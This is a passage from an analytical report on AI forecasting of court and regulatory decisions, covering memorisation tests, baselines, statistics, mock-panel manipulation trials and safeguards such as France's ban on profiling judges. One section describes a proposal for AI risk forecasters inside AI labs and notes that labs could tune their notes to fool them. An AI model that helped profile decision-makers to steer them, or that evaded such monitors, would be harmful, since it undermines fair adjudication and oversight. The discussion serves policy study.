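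In a court version of the test, the model would get a case's name and year and have to answer whether the Court reversed or affirmed. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used a similar prompt but allowed only those two answers. A model that always answered "reverse" would then be right about most modern Supreme Court cases without having memorized any, so the test should also allow "unknown".

The evidence that models memorise Supreme Court decisions is mostly indirect. In the legal philosophy study, models matched the majority in 91% of past cases, all of which had divided the Court. General-purpose models predicted only 76–82% of cases correctly over a whole term, which should have been easier because it included unanimous decisions. Memorisation therefore probably helped with the past cases.

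Other studies give less support. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) tested whether models could sort decisions into topics, which doesn't require remembering who won. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three older models read short summaries of cases that had split the judges, and agreed with the court only 46–54% of the time. If the models had memorised those outcomes, they didn't recall them from the summaries. Recall may depend on how famous a case is and how recognisable the description makes it.

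A tester can also disguise the cases. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes using a language model to replace the case names and citations in legal texts with invented ones, but not to change the facts. A forecaster whose accuracy falls sharply after this change was probably relying on the names. But a model may still recognise a famous case from its facts, so steady accuracy doesn't rule out that it remembers the outcome.

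Many researchers tell a model to ignore what it knows from after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can do this. In one prompt, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, gave it US economic figures for spring 2005, and asked for the Fed's interest rate in May 2006. In a second version, they kept the figures and the 2002 limit but moved the forecast to a date long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the tested models passed.

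In one example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 answered the 2006 question with 5.0%, reasoning that the Fed would raise the rate by a quarter point at each of its next eight meetings, which is exactly what the Fed did. Still, failing the test doesn't prove that a model remembered the outcome. A model might reasonably be less certain when the forecast is for decades, rather than three years, after the last information it may use.

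Their second test checks for a subtler problem. Even a model that can't recall what the Fed decided in 2006 has been trained on a great deal of text about the economy and politics of the time, and it will have much less about next year's. Old decisions can therefore be easier to predict than new ones, even without recall. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model could pass both tests and still have these biases.

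The cleanest way to test prediction on past cases is to use a model trained only on text from before the decisions. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models, each on web text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to predict share prices from about 61,000 headlines. When each model was given only headlines from the year after its training ended, a typical difference in its signal was associated with a difference of 28.3 basis points in the next day's return. The figure rose to 33.0 when the 2024 model was given all the headlines, so hindsight made the forecasts look about a sixth stronger.

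These models are too weak to replace a leading one. They score about 23% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, which is roughly what guessing would get. They couldn't make much sense of a legal brief, but researchers could use models like them to estimate how much hindsight inflates scores on simpler questions.

### Choosing the competition

A model needs to be compared with at least two baselines, one to test whether it has any skill and another to test whether it adds anything to the predictions people can already get easily.

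| Decision | Easy baseline | Harder baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court case | Always "reverse" | Ideology scores combined with questions at the hearing; the FantasySCOTUS crowd |
| Vote in Congress | Always "yes" | Every member votes with their party |
| Fed interest rate | No change | Futures prices on the same day |
| Drug approval | Always "approve" | The agency follows its expert committee |
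| Civil lawsuit | The most common outcome | Lawyers who have read the same filings |

The harder baseline should date from the same day as the model's forecast, and a model that has access to a market price should have to forecast more accurately than that price.

*Mimir voice-to-vote predictor* shows why the second baseline matters. This small model predicts Supreme Court votes partly from the sound of the justices' voices at oral argument. On the 2024 term, it did better than a version without voice data, but the test didn't establish that it did better than a count of how much each justice spoke. With only the first comparison, its developer might have concluded that a justice's tone of voice reveals their vote.

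### Scoring more than the winner

The tester should ask the model for probabilities. The prompt in the *Chatrie* experiment called for confidence ratings of high, medium or low, which can't be converted into a Brier score. The tester should also report how often the model is confident. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, the forecasts that were right 95–97% of the time covered only about one document in twenty.

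Before a decision, testers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If it gives each of five justices a 90% chance of voting to reverse, it shouldn't give the case a 40% chance of reversal. This check doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecaster who answered 50% to everything could pass.

Contested cases need a separate score because agreement on easy cases can hide poor forecasting. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how 32 models would have decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because so many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of decisions. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous decisions to affirm and neither of the two that were 5–4.

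The tester should choose the contested cases in advance, for example those in which the best baseline gives each side at least a 35% chance. If the tester instead waited until the end of the term and scored the 5–4 decisions separately, a forecaster who predicted a 5–4 split in every case would look much more accurate than they are.

A test should also score the reasons forecasters give. One platform in the *Chatrie* test correctly predicted Justice Kavanaugh's vote, but predicted that it would rest on the lack of court supervision over the warrant's later steps, which the majority didn't rule on. Before a ruling, each forecaster could choose the main legal ground and the remedy from a list. Lawyers could then score those choices against the opinion without knowing which forecaster made them.

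### How many cases are enough?

The Experience Model's 82% comes from 46 correct predictions in 56 cases. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/56) ≈ 0.10

The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. That range includes the human crowd's 76% and the 73% scored by always guessing "reverse".

Comparing two forecasters on the same cases is more informative, because the cases on which they agree reveal nothing about which is better. The Experience Model differed from "always reverse" only in the nine cases where it predicted that the Court would affirm. It was right in seven and wrong in two. If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7–2 in either direction would be

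2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/2⁹ = 92/512 ≈ 18%

Luck could easily explain a result like that. The evidence that the model beats the crowd, by 44 cases to 42, is even weaker. At best, the two disagreed on only two cases and the model was right on both. Even then, if two forecasters were equally good, one of them would be right on both cases half the time.

Detecting a real difference between 82% and 76% would take many more cases. If the two forecasters disagreed on a fifth of cases, a test would need about 430 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Supreme Court would take nearly eight terms to decide that many, and some of the justices would probably retire in that time.

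Testing a model on the about 500 votes in 56 cases provides less evidence than 500 independent tests would, because a model that gets the main issue in a case wrong may get most of the nine votes wrong. The developer of the Mimir predictor therefore resampled whole cases when estimating the margin of error.

Repeated runs cause the same problem. The study of unstable legal answers collected 10,000 answers from each model and reports a margin of error of less than one percentage point, which would be right for 10,000 separate cases. If a test asked 500 questions 20 times each and the model gave the same answer to a question every time, the correct margin would be over four points. A more precise estimate of accuracy therefore requires more cases, because extra runs only measure how consistent the model is.

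When many models are tested at once, the best score is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose ten forecasters each have a true accuracy of 73% and make unrelated mistakes. Over 56 cases, the best of the ten would score about 82% on average. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a tester should still name the main model in advance or retest the top scorer on new cases.

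### Testing influence

Conditional questions are an easy place to start, and random assignment can prevent confounding. Federal appeals courts generally choose three judges at random for each case. Before the draw, a tester could ask the model for the chance of reversal under every possible panel, then score the forecast for the panel that is drawn. Over hundreds of cases, this would show whether the model can predict how much the choice of judges affects the outcome, but not whether it can find an argument that persuades them.

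Simulations can test different arguments, but their results have to be checked against how real people respond. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had a language model play 30 traders reading transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences. When the simulated traders disagreed more about future interest rates, real market rates tended to move more the next day, with a correlation of about 0.5. The relationship also held for conferences since January 2025, which the model couldn't have learned about in training.

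Collodel suggests that central banks could use the simulation to try out different wordings before a press conference. But the test used only statements the bank actually made, so the result doesn't show that the simulation can predict the effect of changing a sentence. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign real traders one of two drafts and compare their reactions with the simulated ones.

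A similar trial could measure influence over a panel. Retired judges, lawyers or former officials would agree to sit on mock panels and decide invented cases. They would supply earlier opinions or answer practice cases for an AI system to learn from. The researchers would then give randomly chosen advocates the system's forecasts of how each panel member will respond to different arguments.

Advocates without forecasts should have the same AI system for legal research and drafting, but no information about the panel. If they had no AI, the trial would measure the value of AI help in general. Each case should be argued before several panels, sometimes with forecasts and sometimes without, so that one side's stronger argument doesn't distort the comparison. In some hearings both sides should get forecasts, to show whether the advantage cancels out.

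The main measure would be how often the advocate wins. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 hearings in each group. Panel members could also rate each side's case from 0 to 100, which reveals smaller changes than a yes-or-no vote.

A higher win rate could come from clearer argument or from manipulation. To tell which, testers could write cases in which one side has a serious legal weakness and have independent lawyers confirm that this side should lose. If forecasts mostly help the stronger side, panels may be making better decisions, but if they help the weaker side win, advocates have found a way to exploit the panel.

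Before panel members consent, they should be told that a system will profile them and that advocates may use the profile to persuade them, although the researchers can't reveal which hearings involve forecasts until afterwards. Advocates should follow the normal rules against lying to a court. Researchers shouldn't use pending cases or profile serving judges, who haven't agreed to it and whose real decisions might be affected. They should also delete the profiles when the study ends, since a file on what persuades a retired judge could help someone who later appears before that judge in an arbitration.

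Deciding whether to publish the results is harder. Courts and agencies can't judge the risk without knowing whether the forecasts worked, and if only striking results were published, the risk would look larger than it is. But a detailed account of what worked could help people manipulate decisions. A reasonable compromise is to register the trial in advance and publish its design and the size of the effect whatever the result, but show the individual profiles and the most effective prompts only to reviewers. If the effect came from ordinary good advocacy, such as answering a judge's main worry first, there would be little reason to withhold the details.

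### A worked specification

Suppose a tester evaluates a new model on federal appeals, which are far more numerous than Supreme Court cases. The tester takes the next 600 appeals due for argument in a chosen group of courts and includes every one that ends in a ruling. The model gets the lower court's decision and the briefs, and it cannot search for other information. It makes one forecast for each possible panel before the judges are drawn, and another the day after the hearing, using the transcript. Each forecast gives the probability that the court will leave the lower court's judgment in place, the probability of each judge's vote, and the most likely legal ground. The tester publishes a hash of the forecasts on the day the model makes them.

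The test compares the AI model with the base rate, with a simple statistical model based on the type of case and the judges' past votes, and with appellate lawyers who forecast a random 150 of the cases. The main score is the Brier score, which is also reported separately for cases that the statistical model rated as close. If the AI model and a competitor disagreed on a fifth of the 600 cases, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about five percentage points. Clearly beating all three competitors would show that the AI model is useful for planning and settlement.

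The second part has 400 mock hearings of invented cases, each with a side that independent lawyers think should lose. The advocate for that side always has the same AI system, but gets its forecasts of the panel in only a random half of the hearings. Suppose the weaker side wins 30% of the time without forecasts and 45% with them. That 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

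That result should raise concern even if the model's accuracy in the first part was ordinary. If the model instead predicted 85% of the real appeals correctly but the weaker side still won 30% of its mock hearings, the model would be a good forecaster, but there would be no evidence that its forecasts help a bad case win.

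## Which safeguards would keep the benefits and limit the misuse?

The most promising safeguards limit what a party can do with a forecast without making the forecast worse. If a court assigns judges at random, for example, a company can still estimate its chances, but it can't pick the judge most likely to rule in its favor. Making decisions harder to predict also hurts people who want to obey the law or settle a dispute. France has made it a crime to profile named judges, which protects judges but makes it harder for the public to detect a biased one.

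### How predictable decisions help

People are more likely to follow a rule if they know how a court will apply it. Stiglitz points out that when a court holds one company liable for an accident, this prevents other accidents only if other companies expect the same treatment. Suppose a waste site will leak unless its owner spends €200,000 on a liner, and the neighbours will sue for €1 million if it leaks. An owner who thinks the neighbours have a 10% chance of winning expects to lose €100,000 and doesn't buy the liner. If a good forecast puts their chance at 40%, the expected loss is €400,000 and the liner is worth buying.

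But a better forecast could also lead to more leaks. An owner who had feared a 40% chance of losing in court, and learned that it was 10%, would not spend the money to prevent a leak. Forecasts help people comply with the law as courts enforce it, so they do the most good where people underestimate the risk of losing.

Forecasts can also help disputes settle sooner. In the earlier example of the builder and the customer, a trial made sense only if their estimates of the builder's chances differed by more than 30 percentage points. If the builder says 80% and the customer says 40%, they go to trial. If a forecast they both trust moves them to 65% and 50%, they can settle. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes narrowed people's disagreements.

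### Forecasts of harm as a trigger for regulation

Regulators could also use forecasts, though to predict harm rather than decisions. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters inside every leading AI laboratory. The forecasters would have read-only access to code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned. If the estimates rose above a set level, the laboratory would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had stayed low for a fixed period.

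Many existing proposals require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, because the dangerous change could happen in an ability nobody was measuring.

The forecasts would need exact terms. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Nobody could check such a forecast against a long record. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years, and in that case a forecaster who had said 0.1% would look as good as one who had said 1%. Abaluck would therefore first test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark scores, and compare them with superforecasters and prediction markets.

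Good results on release dates wouldn't show that the forecasters could estimate the risk of a pandemic, though. Also, if a forecast is high enough to stop a release, nobody finds out what the release would have done, so the forecast can't be checked against the outcome. A forecaster could then exaggerate the risk without hurting its score, as with the forecasts that Boeken and colleagues studied.

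Abaluck acknowledges that the forecasts wouldn't show which response would work, since that requires a causal forecast. Abaluck also leaves most thresholds open, specifying only that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, which few people would dispute.

A laboratory would have a strong reason to predict the forecasters' responses and adjust its research notes to keep their risk estimates low, much as a litigant might practise on a copy of an AI judge. Abaluck proposes using several different models, not telling laboratories which ones, and penalising those that hide information, with criminal charges as the most severe penalty. To protect trade secrets, the models would run in sealed systems that release only the probabilities, except to regulators, who could also read the explanations. A company might therefore have to stop work because of a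 probability whose basis it couldn't examine or challenge.

### What accurate forecasts could cost

Even without manipulation, good forecasts could slow changes in the law by discouraging people from bringing cases they would lose under existing rules. Courts can reconsider a rule only when someone brings such a case. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ended legal segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, had doubted that a majority would overturn the earlier ruling that allowed segregation, and a model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have predicted a loss.

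Suppose 20 people could challenge an outdated rule, each with an independent 5% chance of success. If all of them sue, the chance that at least one wins is 64%. If 15 of them give up because of a forecast, the chance falls to 23%. Giving up may be a sensible choice for each of the 15, but it makes the rule much more likely to survive.

*Brown* went ahead despite the doubts, and campaigners will often bring a case they expect to lose. Stiglitz therefore expects forecasts to slow the law's development rather than stop it. He worries more about ordinary cases, in which courts adjust a rule slightly to fit new facts. Most of those cases have no campaigners behind them. Forecasts could also encourage some unlikely claims, if a model gave a 15% chance to one that lawyers had considered hopeless.

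When a dispute settles, the court doesn't publish an opinion explaining who should have won. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about online consumer contracts, leaving that area of law less developed. Forecasting didn't cause that decline, but it could have the same effect elsewhere by encouraging settlements. The problem might partly correct itself, because with fewer new decisions to learn from, models would get worse, parties would misjudge their chances more often, and more cases would reach court. Stiglitz doesn't think this would necessarily leave the legal system healthy.

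Judges might also start to follow the forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice Roberts worried aloud that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges gave in, they would repeat old patterns in cases that deserved a fresh look. The forecasts would also become self-fulfilling, which would raise the model's measured accuracy and give its developer no reason to suspect a problem.

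### Should AI systems refuse to make these forecasts?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between restricting what AI systems can do and changing the rest of society so that a given ability does less harm. Restrictions tend to block good uses along with bad ones and become harder to maintain as more people can build or modify capable models.

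A model that refused to predict court decisions wouldn't help a tenant decide whether to sue, and a rich law firm could still train its own. The firm could start from a model that anyone can download, as Stiglitz did.

A narrower restriction makes more sense. An AI company could let its models estimate the chance that a licensing board will approve an application, but not let them search for a member's private debts or family troubles to use as pressure. This would probably stop some casual misuse, with little inconvenience to honest users. A rule on requests for the argument most likely to persuade a particular judge would be harder to write, because finding such arguments is part of a lawyer's normal work.

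Bernardi and colleagues divide the other kind of safeguard by when it acts. Some make the harmful use harder or riskier, some stop it from succeeding, and some repair the damage afterwards. A licensing board could punish applicants who submit fake letters, check letters before it votes, or reopen a decision that relied on them. The board could do any of these without finding out whether the applicant used a forecast.

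Checking letters needn't be expensive, because a board can contact a random sample of the senders. Suppose it received 20,000 letters and contacted 200 senders. If 20% of them denied writing, the board could estimate the share of all 20,000 letters that the named senders didn't write to within about six percentage points. It would have to allow for people who don't reply, since many of them will be real supporters who are busy.

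### What courts could hide

Stiglitz suggests that courts could adjust how predictable they are by controlling the information that models use. The mildest option is to change when they announce which judges will hear an appeal. US federal appeals courts already vary widely in this. The D.C. Circuit names the judges about two months before the hearing and the Eighth Circuit about one month before. Many others give one or two weeks' notice, and three courts wait until the morning of the hearing.

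If a court discloses the judges on a panel late, a party has less time to tailor its argument to them, or to settle because it has drawn a hostile panel. Harry Edwards, a D.C. Circuit judge, welcomed such settlements but disputed that the choice of judges affected outcomes.

AI probably makes late disclosure of the panel less effective. A court with 12 judges has 220 possible panels of three. No human team would prepare a separate plan for each, but an AI system could do it overnight, and a lawyer could pick the right one on the morning of the hearing. The lawyer still couldn't tailor the written briefs to the panel, because they have to be filed before it is announced.

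Disclosing the judges late may also do little harm to settlement. If half of the possible panels would give the plaintiff an 80% chance of winning and the other half 20%, both sides can settle based on the 50% average before they know the judges.

Courts could also stop naming the author of each opinion. This could work even at the Supreme Court, where everyone knows in advance who will decide. Stiglitz stresses that an unsigned opinion can still explain its reasoning fully. But leaving opinions unsigned makes individual judges less accountable, and judges might write or vote differently if their names weren't attached.

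The strongest option is to publish no dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single unsigned opinion, France's highest administrative court doesn't allow dissents, and Germany's Constitutional Court didn't publish them until 1971. A forecaster could still learn from who won each case but would find it much harder to identify the pivotal member. Of Stiglitz's three proposals, this one does the most to let people plan around decisions while making it harder to steer them, because a company deciding whether to settle needs to know the likely outcome, not who is likely to cast the deciding vote.

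Hiding how each judge voted also has the greatest drawbacks. Dissents expose weak reasoning and sometimes become the law years later, and Stiglitz calls ending them in the United States a "dramatic step". The change would also take a long time to work there, because forecasters already have years of votes by the sitting justices. Where a judge's identity adds little to a forecast, as in Zambrano's study of French custody appeals, hiding it would reduce transparency and make forecasts only slightly less accurate.

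### France's ban on profiling judges

A 2016 law committed France to publishing its court decisions online for free. The completed system should release about two million a year. Before the decisions went online, an official study warned that people might score judges and use the scores to target them or shop for a favourable court, according to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a blog post by pommedeterresautee, who gave evidence in that debate.

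The French parliament responded in 2019 with a ban that began as Terlier, Forteza and colleagues' *Amendement n° 1425* (2018). It forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks with the aim or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Because the text forbids reuse, it seems to cover even a profile that a law firm keeps to itself, although ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* describes it as a ban on publishing.

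Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings of judges, and gave as examples claims that one judge is harsher than another or that a judge rules for women more often than for men. But the ban can also hide evidence that a judge favours one sex, which may be illegal and which the public has good reason to want to know. Researchers can still study differences between judges if they hide the names, as Zambrano did. Such studies can show that it matters which judge hears a case, but a parent in a custody case can't use them to find out whether their own judge is unusual.

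The ban is hard to enforce against private use. A firm that profiles judges for its own lawyers leaves no public trace, and anyone, including a company abroad, can download the decisions in bulk. The law probably restrains publishers and academics more than it restrains a well-funded litigant, who has more to gain from influencing a case.

Judges' names mostly stayed public. A judge can have their name removed only by showing a particular risk to safety or privacy. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written by a working group, found this inadequate at a time when people were threatening judges by name on social media. The group voted almost unanimously to remove the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers from the public versions of decisions. Under its proposal, legal publishers and technology companies could get fuller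 versions through paid licences, and the ban on profiling would remain.

A 2026 criminal justice bill included an article to hide the names of judges and clerks. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one aim was to prevent profiling with generative AI. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues argued in *Amendement n° 26* (2026) that rich private companies could rebuild the missing data while citizens and independent researchers could not. The house adopted their amendment in June, which deleted the article. The bill then went to a joint committee of both houses, which agreed on a new text in July.

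K/Bidi and colleagues have a strong point, because hiding names stops a casual user from looking up a judge but doesn't stop a large firm, whose lawyers appear before the same judges every week, from keeping its own records. Hiding names is therefore easier to justify as a protection against threats than against expert forecasting.

Germany publishes only about 1% of its decisions, usually with the judges' names, according to the Ministère de la Justice. Spain publishes many more, but in a format that makes bulk analysis difficult. It gives selected publishers usable versions under contract. Modern language models can read messy documents, so the format is probably a weaker barrier than it used to be. The United States publishes judges' names and doesn't restrict what companies do with them.

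### Limiting the choices a forecast opens up

Randomly assigning cases to judges directly limits forum shopping, as it did with the patent cases in Waco, Texas. A company's lawyers could still predict how each of the dozen judges who might get the case would rule and use the average prediction to negotiate a settlement.

Random assignment may lose the court some expertise if one judge no longer handles most of the cases in a difficult field. It also works only within the pool of judges, so a company can still choose between courts if the law lets it. And it doesn't make the judges agree, so two companies with identical cases could get different results by luck. That is fairer than letting one of them choose its judge, but it still isn't equal treatment.

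Assigning cases to judges at random makes it harder for litigants to choose a judge. But it also makes comparisons between judges more reliable, which helps litigants work out how to approach the judge they are assigned.

Disclosure rules for lobbyists are easier to enforce when they cover meetings, payments and organised letter-writing campaigns, which leave more evidence than forecasts do. Forecasts are made in private, so a rule requiring lobbyists to report every one would be nearly impossible to check. If a company used a forecast to find the undecided member of a licensing board, then met that member four times and no one else, a public log would show those meetings. Opponents could then ask for their own meeting before the vote.

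Logs like these would create work for small groups, which have fewer staff to fill in forms. They would also give forecasters better data on whom officials listen to. That seems acceptable, since the companies with the best contacts already have much of this information.

### Giving both sides the forecast

If only one side can predict the decision, it can settle on better terms and prepare a better argument. One remedy is to make the tools cheap for everyone. Running a model is no longer the main expense, but court records can be. US federal courts charge $0.10 a page for online access, so 50 pages from each of 10,000 cases would cost $50,000 before caps and exemptions. Free sites now offer millions of decisions. Stiglitz suggests that courts that want their decisions to be more predictable could go further and make their case records free for machines to read.

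A court could also give both sides the same forecast at the start of a case. This would probably help most in ordinary disputes over rent, debts or benefits, where many people have no lawyer and there are enough past cases to test the model. The court should report how well the forecasts have matched outcomes, and keep the forecasts from the judge to avoid the pressure that Roberts described. It should also explain that a low chance of winning doesn't mean the claim is wrong. Otherwise, people will drop some of the cases that would have improved the law.

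Giving both sides the same forecast doesn't make them equally able to act on it. A company that learns its application for a plant will probably fail can hire engineers and redesign the plant. Neighbours who oppose the plant may not be able to afford an expert to testify against it, even if they learn that the application will probably succeed. Help with paying for evidence may be more useful to them than a better forecast.

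### What existing rules cover

France's law explicitly covers prediction, but it protects only judges and court clerks. It wouldn't stop a company from profiling members of a licensing board or a legislature.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, reaches further because it covers personal data about anyone. The Ministère de la Justice explains that private companies that process published court decisions rely on their "legitimate interest" in doing so, which they can do unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The law also forbids processing data on political opinions, with narrow exceptions. A company that labelled each judge or official as left- or right-wing might therefore need one of those exceptions, whereas a forecast that used only the type of case would raise fewer problems.

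Abaluck notes that several AI developers' safety frameworks already call for estimates of future risk before a release. Google DeepMind's framework also tracks stealth and situational awareness, but a model could score low on both and still be very good at identifying which official a lobbyist should approach. To cover this risk, a developer could run mock hearings like those in the previous section and set a limit on how far the model's forecasts may raise the weaker side's chance of winning. If a model exceeded that limit, the developer could restrict the profiling of individual decision-makers while still letting people ask how their case is likely to end.
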